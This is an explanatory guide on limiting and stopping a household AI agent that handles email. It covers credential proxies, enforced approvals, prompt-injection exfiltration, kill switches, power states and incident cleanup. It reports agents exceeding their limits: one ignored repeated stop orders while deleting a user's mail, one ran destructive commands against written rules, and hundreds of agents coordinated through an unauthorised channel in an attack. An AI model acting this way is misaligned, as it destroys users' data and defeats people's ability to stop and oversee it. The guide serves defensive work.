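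Spending and rate limits reduce the damage a misused credential can cause before someone notices. For credentials that a coding agent can see, Willison recommends accounts with strict spending limits and no access to live systems. An agent limited to 20 deletions an hour would need more than ten days to empty a mailbox of 5,000 messages. A rate limit does little against theft, since one message can contain all the owner's tax documents. Few ordinary mail accounts let the owner set a rate limit, so a program between the agent and the provider has to enforce it.

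### Keeping the credential away from the agent

A credential proxy is a program that holds the token and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. OpenShell's supervisor does this, as does SideKernel with the user's Claude login. The agent never receives the token, so it can't leak it, and an attacker who copies the agent's whole disk can't log in to the mailbox from elsewhere.

But while the agent is running, it can still use the token through the proxy. If the proxy adds the token to every request, a hijacked agent can delete the mailbox as easily as if it held the token. So the proxy has to check what each request would do. It could allow requests to read messages and save drafts, for example, and refuse the rest, even if the token permits them all. This check is useful when a provider doesn't offer a token narrow enough for the task.

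Like a firewall rule, the proxy has to run where the agent can't change it, which means outside the agent's VM or at least under a separate user account. The owner also has to find and cancel the old tokens. A proxy at PocketOS would not have helped while the other token was still in its file.

### Why "confirm before acting" is not a limit

An instruction such as "confirm before acting" is only part of the text the model reads. If the model requests a deletion without confirming, the harness carries it out, as it did in Summer Yue's inbox, because nothing in the software requires the owner's approval first.

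PocketOS had written rules too. Crane says that Cursor's instructions and the project's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked, and he calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had broken, which he describes as a confession. The list is evidence that the rules were in the text given to the model, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because a model will write a plausible explanation whenever someone asks for one.

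Microsoft takes the same view of written rules. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes Nadim Abdo, who runs the company's identity and network access business: "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." He thinks the controls have to be outside the model, where it can't bypass them.

An enforced approval works differently from an instruction. A program outside the model holds the request, shows it to the owner, and passes it on only after the owner agrees. Two details determine whether this is worth anything:

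- The owner has to see the request itself, with the real recipient and attachments. A summary by the agent could be wrong or, after a prompt injection, deliberately misleading.
- The answer has to come by a route that the agent can't use. Crane suggests that services confirm destructive operations by text message, by email or by asking for the name of the thing to be deleted. Email is a poor choice for an inbox agent, which would read the confirmation code, and an agent can type a name as easily as a person can.

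Software meant to enforce a limit can also have bugs. Crane mentions a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, the setting that should have restricted the agent.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many harmless requests start to approve them without reading. Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent, Claude Code, who didn't know what the study was about. Once per session, the researchers replaced a permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Willison, who reported the study in August 2026, finds the effect believable and says that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour.

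Testers in a paid study may be less careful than people whose own files are at stake, so people at home could well refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. That share would have to be several times higher before an owner could rely on manual approval. A small office might want two people to approve each request, but if each independently refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, about 75% would still get through.

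Anthropic's remedy is to ask people for fewer approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most plans in August, an automatic check handles most approvals instead. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, reports that this check would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. That is a large improvement on the testers, but about one dangerous command in nine would still have got through.

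The household can make its approvals more useful by naming a few actions that need one and letting everything else run or fail without a question. For the inbox agent, these might be:

- sending a message
- deleting anything permanently
- changing a forwarding rule or connecting another app
- installing an add-on

The agent should never need the owner's approval to read a message. If the owner approves more than a handful of requests a day, the agent either has too few permissions for its task or is doing something outside that task.

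### IronCurtain

IronCurtain, which the security engineer Niels Provos released in February 2026, puts a separate program in charge of deciding which requests need approval. The agent never acts on the owner's system directly. It writes a small program that runs in isolation, and each time this program tries to use a tool, the request goes to a trusted process outside. That process allows the request, refuses it or asks the owner. It also keeps the credentials, so the agent never sees them. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* explains how the process gets its rules:

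1. The owner writes a "constitution", a set of principles and concrete guidance in plain English.
2. An AI model translates this text into precise rules for each tool.
3. Another component invents test cases to look for gaps and contradictions, and a verifier compares the rules with what the owner wrote.
4. A further component, the judge, revises the rules until they match the text as well as it can manage.

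When a request arrives, the process first applies fixed rules that block any access to the constitution or the logs, block unrecognized tools, and allow work that stays inside the sandbox. It then checks each part of the request separately against the owner's rules and applies the strictest result.

Suppose the household's constitution lets the agent write to people in the address book but requires it to ask before sending any tax document outside the household. The agent then tries to email last year's tax return to the accountant. The accountant is in the address book, so the recipient is allowed, but the attachment needs approval. The owner gets an approval request showing both the recipient and the attachment. The result would be the same if hidden instructions in an email had prompted the request, because the rules were finished before the email arrived and the agent can't edit them.

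The weak point is that an AI model translates an ordinary text into the rules, and it could misread "tax document" as only the files in one folder. The verifier reduces this risk, but it would still help for the owner to test a few requests that should fail. IronCurtain also can't stop mistakes within the rules, such as a wrong figure in a letter to the accountant. If it asks for approval too often, its owner will start clicking "yes", as the testers in Anthropic's study did. Provos describes the project as an early research effort, so it is too soon to rely on it for a family's mail.

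### Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions

IronCurtain's rules stay the same until the owner changes the constitution. Dynamic Permissions, which Microsoft announced on 19 October 2026 according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), adjusts an agent's rights to the task at hand. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* explains that the agent has its own identity and starts without permanent rights. It receives the rights an approved task requires, never more than its user has, and they shrink or expire when the task changes or ends. The company can require a person's approval for actions with serious consequences.

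This removes the kind of leftover access that caused the trouble at PocketOS, but an agent with the right permissions can still read a malicious document halfway through its task. Microsoft therefore combines Dynamic Permissions with two other features. Dynamic Agent Risk continuously estimates how dangerous the agent's behaviour is, using signals from its accounts, data, network connections and actions. Dynamic Conditional Access restricts the agent's rights as that estimate rises.

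Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes expense claims. If the agent reads suspicious instructions and then tries something unrelated to expenses, the system can remove its permission to approve claims but let it keep reviewing them. If the risk rises further, the system can isolate or stop the agent.

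The method depends on recognising an unrelated action in time. That is easier with expense claims than with a family's mail, where writing to somebody new is normal. The method is also meant for organisations, since Microsoft lists the new features under its business products Microsoft 365 E7 and Project Perception. A household can copy the basic idea by hand. If the agent needs the tax documents only in spring, the owner can share them in March and stop sharing them in May.

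### Read, draft and a copied folder

The household's agent starts with a token for the whole mailbox and access to the family's shared document folder. The owner replaces that token with one that only allows reading mail and saving drafts. Some mail providers may grant drafting only together with sending, in which case a proxy can hold the broader token and refuse requests to send. If the provider uses a separate server for outgoing mail, the router can also block that server.

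The owner also gives the agent a folder of copies instead of access to the shared folder, as in the arrangement with fresh accounts. Finished versions go back into the family's folder only after the owner has looked at them. The table compares the worst plausible outcome of several failures under the two arrangements.

| What goes wrong | Full mailbox and shared folder | Read and draft rights, copied folder |
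|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands "clean up" | It deletes years of mail and the family's only copy of a document | It spoils a copy and writes useless drafts |
| An email contains hidden instructions to forward bank letters | The letters reach the attacker within seconds, and the agent deletes the evidence | A draft to a strange address waits for the owner |
| An attacker requests a password reset for the family's shopping account | The agent forwards the reset link | The agent can read the link but can't mail it |
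| An attacker steals the token | The attacker reads, sends and deletes mail from any computer | The attacker reads all mail from any computer, including password resets |
| The agent writes something false in a reply | The reply goes out under the owner's name | The owner has a chance to notice before sending |

Stolen tokens remain the most serious problem. A thief whose token gives read access to the owner's email can request password resets for the owner's other accounts and use the emailed links, without any help from the agent. The best protection is a proxy that keeps the token out of the agent's reach. A login check that doesn't use email, such as an authenticator app, protects accounts that a thief could otherwise enter with just a reset link.

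This restriction makes the agent safer but less convenient. An agent that can only read and draft can't move newsletters to the Reading folder, so it can no longer carry out the original request to "sort my inbox". It can still suggest which senders belong in which folder. The owner can turn these suggestions into filter rules at the mail provider, which then sorts the mail without an agent. Having to send drafts by hand is less inconvenient, because most people would read an important reply before sending it anyway.

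### Testing the lethal trifecta

With full mailbox access, the household's agent has all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and outward communication. Willison considers filters that catch 95% of attacks inadequate because an attacker can keep rewording malicious instructions until one version works. He thinks users can stay safe only by avoiding the combination. The trifecta describes data theft, so it doesn't cover accidents like the one at PocketOS.

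Anthropic has since claimed that it has nearly solved the problem. It commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The test also covered coding agents, so it is weak evidence about agents that handle email. Willison would like to believe the claim but wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any automatic check could catch a malicious software package that the agent installs for an apparently good reason.

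Until there is such confirmation, the household can try removing each of the three elements.

When the agent has fresh accounts, its mailbox receives only newsletters and school notices. A hijacked agent could leak nothing from it more sensitive than something like the date of a school trip, a loss most families could tolerate. The forwarding rule should list the senders to include, because a list of senders to exclude would miss the next bank the family joins. This arrangement works well until the owner wants help with a letter from the bank, which gives the agent access to private data again.

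The household can do much less about untrusted content, because almost everything in an inbox comes from other people. It could restrict the agent to messages from known senders, which would keep out most strangers. But attackers can forge a sender's address or take over a friend's account, and a trustworthy newsletter may carry text from advertisers. The restriction would reduce the number of attacks, but the agent would still read some untrusted content.

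**Outward communication.** Willison considers outward communication the easiest element to cut without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available for personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts the outgoing connections that an attacker could use to collect data, without relying on an AI model's judgement. For the household's agent, the equivalent is a token that doesn't permit sending, no web browsing, and a firewall that permits only a few services.

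A few small gaps remain. Willison has collected reports of researchers extracting data from products made by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others through connections the products permitted. In a case from May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval, and opening one could leak data because the message loaded images from an outside server. Opening a draft could leak data the same way, so the owner should turn off automatic image loading in the mail program. Data can also leave through the connection to the model provider unless a proxy checks whose key the agent is using.

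Cutting off outward communication doesn't prevent the injection itself. OpenAI says hidden instructions can still make an answer wrong while Lockdown Mode is on. In the household's case, a hijacked agent might draft a reply that gives the accountant a different bank account for the tax refund, and the owner might send it.

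## Physical shutdown: how to stop the machine

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but the owner also needs a way to interrupt damage that has already started. A kill switch is any means of stopping an AI system without relying on the system to stop itself. Pulling out the power cable qualifies, but a chat message that reads "stop" doesn't, because the agent's own software has to act on it.

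### Five ways to stop an agent

The table starts with the method that relies most on the agent's software and ends with the one that relies on no software.

| Method | What has to work | What it halts | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | The chat service, the harness and usually the model | The current task, if the agent complies | The agent, still running |
| Ending the process | The operating system | The harness | Scripts the agent has started, and any service that restarts the harness |
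| Operating-system shutdown | The operating system | Every program on the computer | The disk's contents and some standby power |
| Unplugging the network | Nothing on the computer | Contact with the mailbox, the hosted model and other machines | Programs on the computer, which can still change its files |
| Cutting the power | Nothing on the computer | Everything on the computer | The disk's contents, possibly with a few damaged files |

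Ending the process may not stop an always-on harness. The harness usually runs as a background service, which the operating system may restart within seconds. The owner therefore has to stop the service itself, then look for scripts that the agent launched, because these can keep running without the harness.

Unplugging the network works well for stopping an inbox agent that is deleting email. The mailbox is on the mail provider's servers, so the deletions stop when the connection is cut, except for requests the provider has already received. If the model is hosted, the harness also can't get further decisions from it. An agent with a local model could keep working on files on the disk.

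The owner can disconnect the agent's computer by unplugging its network cable or blocking it in the router's app, neither of which relies on the computer itself. Turning off Wi-Fi in the computer's settings is less certain because it relies on the operating system.

None of the five methods stops work the agent has already started on other companies' servers, which "What a power switch cannot stop" covers.

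### What happened to Summer Yue's inbox

Yue explained in posts on 23 February 2026, which Willison (2026) reproduces, why she ran to her Mac mini. She had asked OpenClaw to check a second inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's input limit. Yue says her instruction was lost in that step. Her own diagnosis is plausible because a summary can omit an instruction that exists only in the conversation.

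Her screenshot of the chat shows four messages in three minutes:

- At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on.
- At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that".
- At 6:02 she wrote "Stop don't do anything".
- At 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent kept running commands throughout. According to a note in one command, it was meant to move everything older than 15 February to the bin, except mail on a "keep list".

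Afterwards, Yue wrote to the agent that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes this message, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* traces it to one of her screenshots. By her account, ending the processes by hand was enough to stop the agent without cutting the power.

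Some retellings differ from what she posted. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that she twice ordered the agent to stop while it wiped the entire inbox. The screenshot shows three orders to stop, and the command with the keep list would have spared some of the mail. The often-repeated figure of "hundreds of emails" is the agent's estimate, given in its apology, rather than Yue's count.

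PC Gamer raises the possibility that none of it was real, because Yue never sent the word "stop" on its own. Another user had told her that "stop" alone makes OpenClaw abort its task, and that several are needed if several tasks are waiting. The public evidence consists of Yue's own posts, but a director of AI safety would have little reason to invent an embarrassing error, which she called a "rookie mistake".

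If the other user is right, the harness probably checks a message for the exact word before passing it to the model. Yue's longer orders would then have reached the model as ordinary text while it was already carrying out a task. An owner should learn the agent's exact stop command and try it once, but still have another method ready.

### What each second of delay costs

A stop takes effect only after the owner has noticed the problem, decided to act, reached the switch and waited for the machine to respond. In the meantime the agent continues:

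actions completed = action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the switch + time to stop)

Suppose the agent deletes two messages a second. The owner needs 40 seconds to notice, 15 to decide, 35 to reach the mini-computer and 10 to stop it. In those 100 seconds, the agent deletes 200 messages. If the account were limited to 10 deletions a minute, the agent would delete about 17.

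These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which changes the delay but keeps the two rates.

| Situation | Total delay | Lost at 2 a second | Lost at 10 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner walks to the computer | 100 seconds | 200 | 17 |
| Owner cuts the power with a phone | 65 seconds | 130 | 11 |
| A program detects the deletions and ends the agent | 10 seconds | 20 | 2 |
| Owner is asleep | 7 hours | 50,400, or the whole mailbox | 4,200 |

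Yue's case suggests that removing two emails a second is realistic. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900 emails and the agent worked for about four minutes, it removed roughly one to four a second.

A smart plug would have spared Yue the run, because the owner can switch it off from a phone. It works only while the phone can connect to it. The agent shouldn't be able to connect to it, because a hijacked agent could switch the power back on. The plug should therefore be on a different part of the home network from the agent's computer, with a password that the agent has never had.

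At night, noticing a problem takes much longer than everything else, so a faster switch makes hardly any difference. The owner can turn the agent off before going to bed, set a much lower limit on deletions, or have a program stop it automatically. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a May workshop held by NIST, the US government's standards institute, warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

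Few companies seem to have an automatic stop. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a survey from January in which the Cloud Security Alliance asked 418 people who work in IT and security what happens when an agent acts outside its job. Just 11% have a system that blocks the agent automatically, while 38% wait for a person to approve the action and 24% only log it. Waiting for approval can be as safe as blocking if the action is actually on hold and the person reads the request. Logging alone doesn't shorten the time before someone looks at the log.

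The formula applies only to many small actions at a steady rate. It doesn't help with a single disastrous one, like the request that deleted PocketOS's database. A limit also has to count messages rather than requests, because some mail services let a program delete many messages with one request.

### Sleep, hibernation and off

A dark screen doesn't mean an agent has stopped. Computers have several low-power states, and some only pause the agent.

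| State | What still has power | What happens to the agent | What can start the computer again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | The memory, and sometimes the network connection | It pauses and later continues from the same point | A key, the lid, a timer or a network message |
| Hibernation | Little or nothing; the memory's contents are on the disk | It pauses and later continues from the same point | The power button, and on many computers a timer or network message |
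| Soft off, the result of "Shut down" | A few parts of the main board | It ends, but may start again with the computer | The power button, a timer, a network message or a management controller |
| Full loss of power | Only the clock, from a small battery | It ends, but may start again with the computer | The return of power, if the settings allow it |

Sleep is the least reliable of the four methods. Many newer Windows laptops can stay online in a form of sleep called Modern Standby, and Macs can wake briefly for background work. Closing the lid may not put a laptop to sleep, because people who run agents often change that setting so that the agents keep running.

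Hibernation uses almost no power, but it saves a hijacked agent's state in the middle of its task. When the owner turns the computer back on, the agent can resume before anyone opens its window.

"Shut down" ends the agent, but on many Windows PCs a feature called Fast Startup saves the state of the kernel and its drivers to the disk and reloads it at the next start. "Restart" loads the kernel and drivers fresh. The difference rarely matters for an agent running under an ordinary account, though it could if an attacker has gained administrator rights and installed a driver.

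### What keeps a computer on or turns it back on

A laptop has a battery, so unplugging the charger doesn't stop it. The owner can't quickly remove the battery from most recent laptops, so they have to use the power button. A short press only sends a request to the operating system. Holding the button down, usually for about ten seconds, makes the hardware cut the power without involving the operating system.

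A mini-computer may also be plugged into a backup battery, which keeps it running through a power cut or when the owner unplugs the battery from the wall. The owner should instead unplug the cable from the computer itself and check for a second source of power. Some small computers can draw power from a monitor through a USB-C cable, and a Raspberry Pi with the right add-on can draw it from the network cable.

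Three other features can start a computer that somebody has turned off:

- With Wake-on-LAN, the network card keeps listening while the rest of the computer is off. It turns the computer on when it receives a short message containing its own hardware address 16 times. The ordinary version needs no password, so any device on the home network could send this message.
- A management controller is a small separate processor that runs on standby power and lets an administrator control the computer remotely, whatever the state of its operating system. Servers often have one, and many business PCs have a similar system from Intel called AMT. A spare mini-computer that used to belong to a company may still have it set up.
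- Many computers can start automatically when power returns after a cut. On PCs the option is in the firmware settings, and on Macs it is in the energy settings.

The household can turn off the first two if nobody uses them. In a small office, a management controller can also serve as a kill switch if the agent can't log in to it, because someone can use it to cut a server's power from another building.

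Automatic start is harder to give up, because an always-on agent needs it after a real power cut. But with it on, a visitor who plugs the mini-computer back in may restart the agent. The household can let the computer start automatically and have the owner start the agent by hand. A Mac with disk encryption on already works this way when somebody has to type the password after every restart.

### An immediate or a controlled stop

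Engineers who design factory machines have to decide whether a stop should cut the power at once or bring the machine to rest first. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled halt, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

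An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine. Cutting the power isn't always quicker or safer, because a heavy blade may keep spinning for a long time when its motor could have braked it. The standard also requires that resetting the emergency stop must not restart the machine, but an agent's computer can restart at that point if it is set to start automatically.

For a computer, unplugging the power cable is a category 0 stop, and an orderly shutdown followed by unplugging is category 1. Pausing the agent while the computer stays on resembles category 2. Unlike a saw, an agent does much of its damage remotely, through the network, so the owner can disconnect the network at once and still shut down the computer in a controlled way.

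A controlled stop is safer mainly because a sudden loss of power can damage data. This risk is fairly small on a modern PC or Mac, where the file system can usually recover and lose only the last few seconds of changes. A database may lose more, and an interrupted firmware update can leave a computer unable to start. The memory cards in Raspberry Pis are also more prone to damage. A recent backup covers most of this, so the risk of damaged files is a poor reason to delay cutting the power while an agent is deleting files.

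A controlled stop has its own risk because the operating system gives each program some time to close, which a harness could use to finish another step. An unsaved document can also hold up the shutdown until someone answers a question on the screen. The owner can solve this by setting a deadline, such as 30 seconds, after which the power goes off.

### Keeping the evidence

Cutting the power also erases the computer's memory, including the list of running programs, their open connections, any log entries not yet saved to disk and the text the harness was assembling for the model. An investigator may need these to find out whether the agent made a mistake or followed someone's hidden instructions. These records matter more than they would with ordinary software because an AI system may behave differently the next time, which makes an incident hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's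 *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) addresses both needs. It is a voluntary guide by the US government's standards institute (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and cyber security agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, though the agencies add that it may also apply to those who deploy them. In its announcement, NSA (2026) encourages all organisations that use super intelligence to adopt the practices.

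The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes a guide with ten practices, including one on collecting and analysing evidence and another on shutting down unwanted activity. Under the guide, organisations should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. They should also preserve the model's weights and the environment it ran in, as far as an investigation needs them.

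A laboratory can do both quickly if it prepares. The guide recommends a policy that sets out in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, systems that enforce the policy automatically, and mechanisms to block, contain or terminate agent activity rapidly. If the computer continuously copies its logs to another machine, a sudden stop destroys much less evidence.

At home, a one-line policy written in advance shortens the delay before shutdown by removing most of the time spent deciding. One such policy is "If it deletes anything I didn't ask it to, disconnect it first and find out why later."

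The household also has more evidence than it may realise. OpenClaw keeps its session transcripts on the disk, where they survive a power cut, and the mail provider may have its own record of logins and changes. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds of record to collect before they change:

- the prompt and its context
- the available tools
- the log of actions and decisions
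- the permissions the agent held
- the results, and where they went
- the settings

Most of these are in the harness's folder or in the connected accounts. A photo of the screen covers some of the rest.

The owner shouldn't rely on the agent for any of it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends keeping records out of the agent's reach and treating what it says about its own actions as a claim rather than evidence. For Yue's inbox, this would mean trusting the mail provider's figures over the agent's "hundreds".

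If the agent runs in a VM, the owner can usually stop it almost at once and still preserve evidence, because most VM programs can pause the whole VM and save its memory to a file for an investigator to examine. The hypervisor pauses the VM, so this works without the agent's cooperation. The saved file contains the agent's passwords and the text of private mail. The owner should never resume the VM with the network connected.

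### Stopping the laptop

The owner should disconnect the network first if the agent is damaging the mailbox or sending things out. If files on the computer itself are disappearing, or the owner can't tell which is happening, they should cut the power first.

On the laptop, the steps are:

1. Turn off Wi-Fi and pull out any network cable. If local files are disappearing, go straight to step 4.
2. If the agent runs in a VM, pause the VM and save its state. The laptop can stay on, and the remaining steps are unnecessary unless the agent may have got out of the VM.
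3. If the agent runs directly on the laptop, photograph the screen and choose "Shut down". Don't just close the lid.
4. If the laptop is still on after 30 seconds, hold the power button until it goes off.
5. Use another device for anything urgent, such as changing a password.

When the owner turns the laptop on again, the agent may start as soon as somebody logs in. Starting in safe mode, which Windows and macOS both offer, skips most programs that normally launch automatically. Blocking the laptop at the router beforehand also helps, in case it reconnects to the Wi-Fi.

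### Stopping the mini-computer

A mini-computer often has no screen, so the owner normally controls it over the network. Disconnecting it from the network also cuts off the owner's remote session, which is the easiest way to shut the computer down properly.

1. Pull out the network cable, or block the computer in the router's app if it uses Wi-Fi. If local files are disappearing, go straight to step 3.
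2. If a screen and keyboard are within reach, connect them, photograph what the agent is doing and shut the computer down from the menu.
3. Pull the power cable out of the back of the computer, rather than out of the wall.
4. Check that all its lights are off. If one is still on, look for another cable that carries power.
5. Leave the power and network cables out, with a note so that nobody helpfully plugs them back in.

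Nobody in the household uses the mini-computer for anything else, so pulling its cable interrupts no other work. The owner might hesitate to shut down the laptop because of an unsaved document. A six-second delay would allow about one more deletion at 10 a minute, but 12 at two a second.

### Why restarting isn't enough

A restart clears the computer's working memory but loads the same disk, so if something on that disk caused the agent's trouble, the trouble comes back. The NIST, NSA and CISA guide recommends that organisations identify and restrict persistence mechanisms, which survive a restart, before an incident. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives two examples: malicious code that relaunches itself and code planted to reopen access later. On the household's computer, the likely places for these mechanisms are the agent's memory, its add-ons, scheduled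 tasks, programs that start at login and settings files that contain commands. The harness may also pick up unfinished tasks or messages after a restart.

How much cleaning is needed depends on what went wrong. If the agent misunderstood an instruction, as seems to have happened with Yue's agent, the owner can restart it with narrower permissions. Yue's agent wrote that it had saved a rule to its memory to show its plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule is harder to lose than a line in a conversation, but it is still an instruction that the agent may fail to follow.

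If the agent followed a stranger's instructions or ran a malicious add-on, the owner should assume that something harmful is still on the computer. The owner can use the same methods to stop an agent whether it was hijacked or exceeded its limits on its own, but a hijacked computer needs more thorough cleaning because an attacker has a motive to leave a way back in. The US guide makes a similar distinction for a different purpose. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent departs from its limits without being told to, and it excludes actions that result from a prompt injection because it counts them as instructed.

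Deleting the suspicious note or file isn't enough in that case, because the owner can't know that it was the only one. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, the guide tells teams to disable the passwords and keys the agent may have used, rebuild the affected systems from verified versions and look for anything the agent left behind. For the mini-computer, this could work as follows:

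1. With the computer still offline, copy the harness's folder to an empty USB drive as evidence. Don't open its files on the laptop.
2. From another device, cancel every credential the agent held.
3. On the laptop, download the operating system from its maker and put it on a second drive.
4. Erase the mini-computer's disk and install the system from that drive. Installing over the old system could leave harmful files in place.
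5. Install the current version of the harness and create new credentials.
6. Copy back only plain documents, from a backup made before the trouble began. Write the memory notes again by hand, or at least read each line first.
7. Add the old add-ons one at a time, and leave out any that the owner doesn't need.

This takes an afternoon the first time. The owner can make it faster after that by saving a complete copy of the disk right after the first installation, before the agent has read any mail. The copy has to be on a drive that is normally unplugged, so the agent can't change it. It will be out of date by the time the owner needs it, so they have to install updates before starting the agent. With a VM, restoring a clean copy takes a few minutes.

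The Vanguard USA reports that, under the guide, operators should check that monitoring, logs, network allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. The household can repeat the firewall tests and then rehearse a shutdown.

### Rehearsing a stop

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" before an agent gets access to any system. The organisation orders the agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access and is no longer doing anything. This check is easy to skip because a message saying "stopped" looks like success. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend drills and simulations for detection, response and recovery.

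The article argues that agents that will work together should be tested together. In July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping one of them would have made little difference, so a household with one agent on the laptop and another on the mini-computer should practise stopping both.

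A drill at home needs a task that is harmless, visible and long enough to interrupt. Renaming files works well:

1. Create a folder with 1,000 empty files and ask the agent to rename them one at a time, about one a second.
2. Start a stopwatch and go to another room.
3. Send the agent's stop command from the phone. Note whether the renaming stops, and how many files it has changed.
4. Start the task again, walk to the computer and end the service. Watch the folder for a minute to see whether the renaming resumes.
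5. Start it a third time and unplug the network. If the agent has written a script for the job, the files will keep changing, which shows what this method leaves running.
6. Start it a last time, save any open work and cut the power.
7. Reconnect the power but not the network. Check whether the computer starts by itself, and whether the agent starts with it.

The number of renamed files gives the delay directly, so the owner doesn't have to guess each part of the formula. The measured delay will be too short, because the owner was expecting the problem and didn't need time to notice it. For a more accurate figure, someone else in the household could start the task at an unannounced time.

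Cutting the power once is a reasonable risk on a computer with a backup, but it doesn't need to be repeated every month. The other steps are worth repeating after an update to the harness or a change to the power settings. Everyone who might be home with the agent should know which cable to pull, and a coloured label on the plug helps.

Small drills can still miss problems. Matthew Rogers of CISA, the cyber security agency, warned that short, isolated tests of power plants and other critical infrastructure can give a false impression until an operator tries the whole system. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* quotes him as saying "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work". For the household, a full test would include rebuilding the mini-computer from its clean copy once, before anything has gone wrong. Owners often discover only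 then that the copy is incomplete or that they stored the disk's recovery key on the computer they have just erased.

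## What a power switch cannot stop

Turning off the mini-computer and unplugging both cables stops everything on it. But an agent with mail and server access can start tasks on other people's computers, and those continue after the shutdown. The owner has to stop each one where it runs.

### What one bad afternoon leaves behind

Suppose the owner hasn't yet narrowed the agent's rights, so it still has a token for the whole mailbox and a copy of the private key to the server that hosts the family's website. At 3:00 pm it reads an email with hidden instructions and follows them. The owner notices at 3:20 and cuts the power. By then the agent has sent a message, changed a mailbox setting, started a program on the website's server, and given an attacker the mailbox token and a copy of the agent's folder.

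| What is left | Why cutting the power doesn't affect it | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| An email giving the accountant a false bank account for the tax refund | The message is already in the accountant's mailbox | Nothing; the owner has to phone the accountant |
| A rule that forwards bank letters to a stranger | The mail provider's servers apply it | Deleting the rule in the mailbox's web settings |
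| A program that sends junk mail from the website's server | It runs in a data centre | Ending it, or shutting down the server, through the hosting company's website |
| The mailbox token in the attacker's hands | It works from any computer | Cancelling the token at the mail provider |
| A copy of the agent on the attacker's server | That server has its own power supply | Cancelling the model key the copy uses |
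| The hosted model | It serves many other customers | Only the provider can stop it |

The sent message is the only item that no switch can undo. Some mail services offer an "undo" button, but it works only because the service waits a few seconds before sending. A message the agent has scheduled for tomorrow is still on the provider's servers and will go out on time unless the owner deletes it there.

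Cancelling the key usually doesn't stop a program that is already running on the website's server, because the server checks the key when somebody logs in. The owner should also end the program, then look for a scheduled task that would start it again. An agent can also keep running in normal use if the product runs its harness on the provider's servers. Shutting down the laptop doesn't stop a long task there, so the owner has to cancel it in the product's app or website.

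The mailbox should come first on the list because anyone who can read it can reset the passwords of other accounts. Changing the mailbox password may not cancel every token, since providers handle this differently, so it is safer to also sign out all devices and remove every connected app.

Credentials that expire can stop an agent without anyone acting. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, who recommends time-bound credentials so that "agents don't operate in perpetuity". If the mailbox token expired at midnight, the thief would lose access even if the owner did nothing, unless the thief also had the credential that renews it.

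The copied folder doesn't contain the hosted model, so the copy of the agent can't get decisions from the model without a valid key. If the attacker gives the copy a different key or connects it to a local model, the household can't switch it off. The owner can still cancel every household credential in the folder, which leaves the copy with old notes and transcripts but no access to the accounts. The owner can also report the server to the company that rents it out.

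### Stopping at the model

Pulling the mini-computer's power cable stops only that machine. Deleting the model key on the provider's website stops the agent there and every copy that uses the same key. An agent can't choose another step without a response from the model, wherever its harness is running.

Cutting off the model may not stop the agent's work. If the agent has already started a script that deletes files one after another, the script will run to the end without the model. The harness may also have a fallback model with its own key, and may switch to it when the owner deletes the first key. The owner needs a list of all the keys, and also has to stop the program running any local fallback model.

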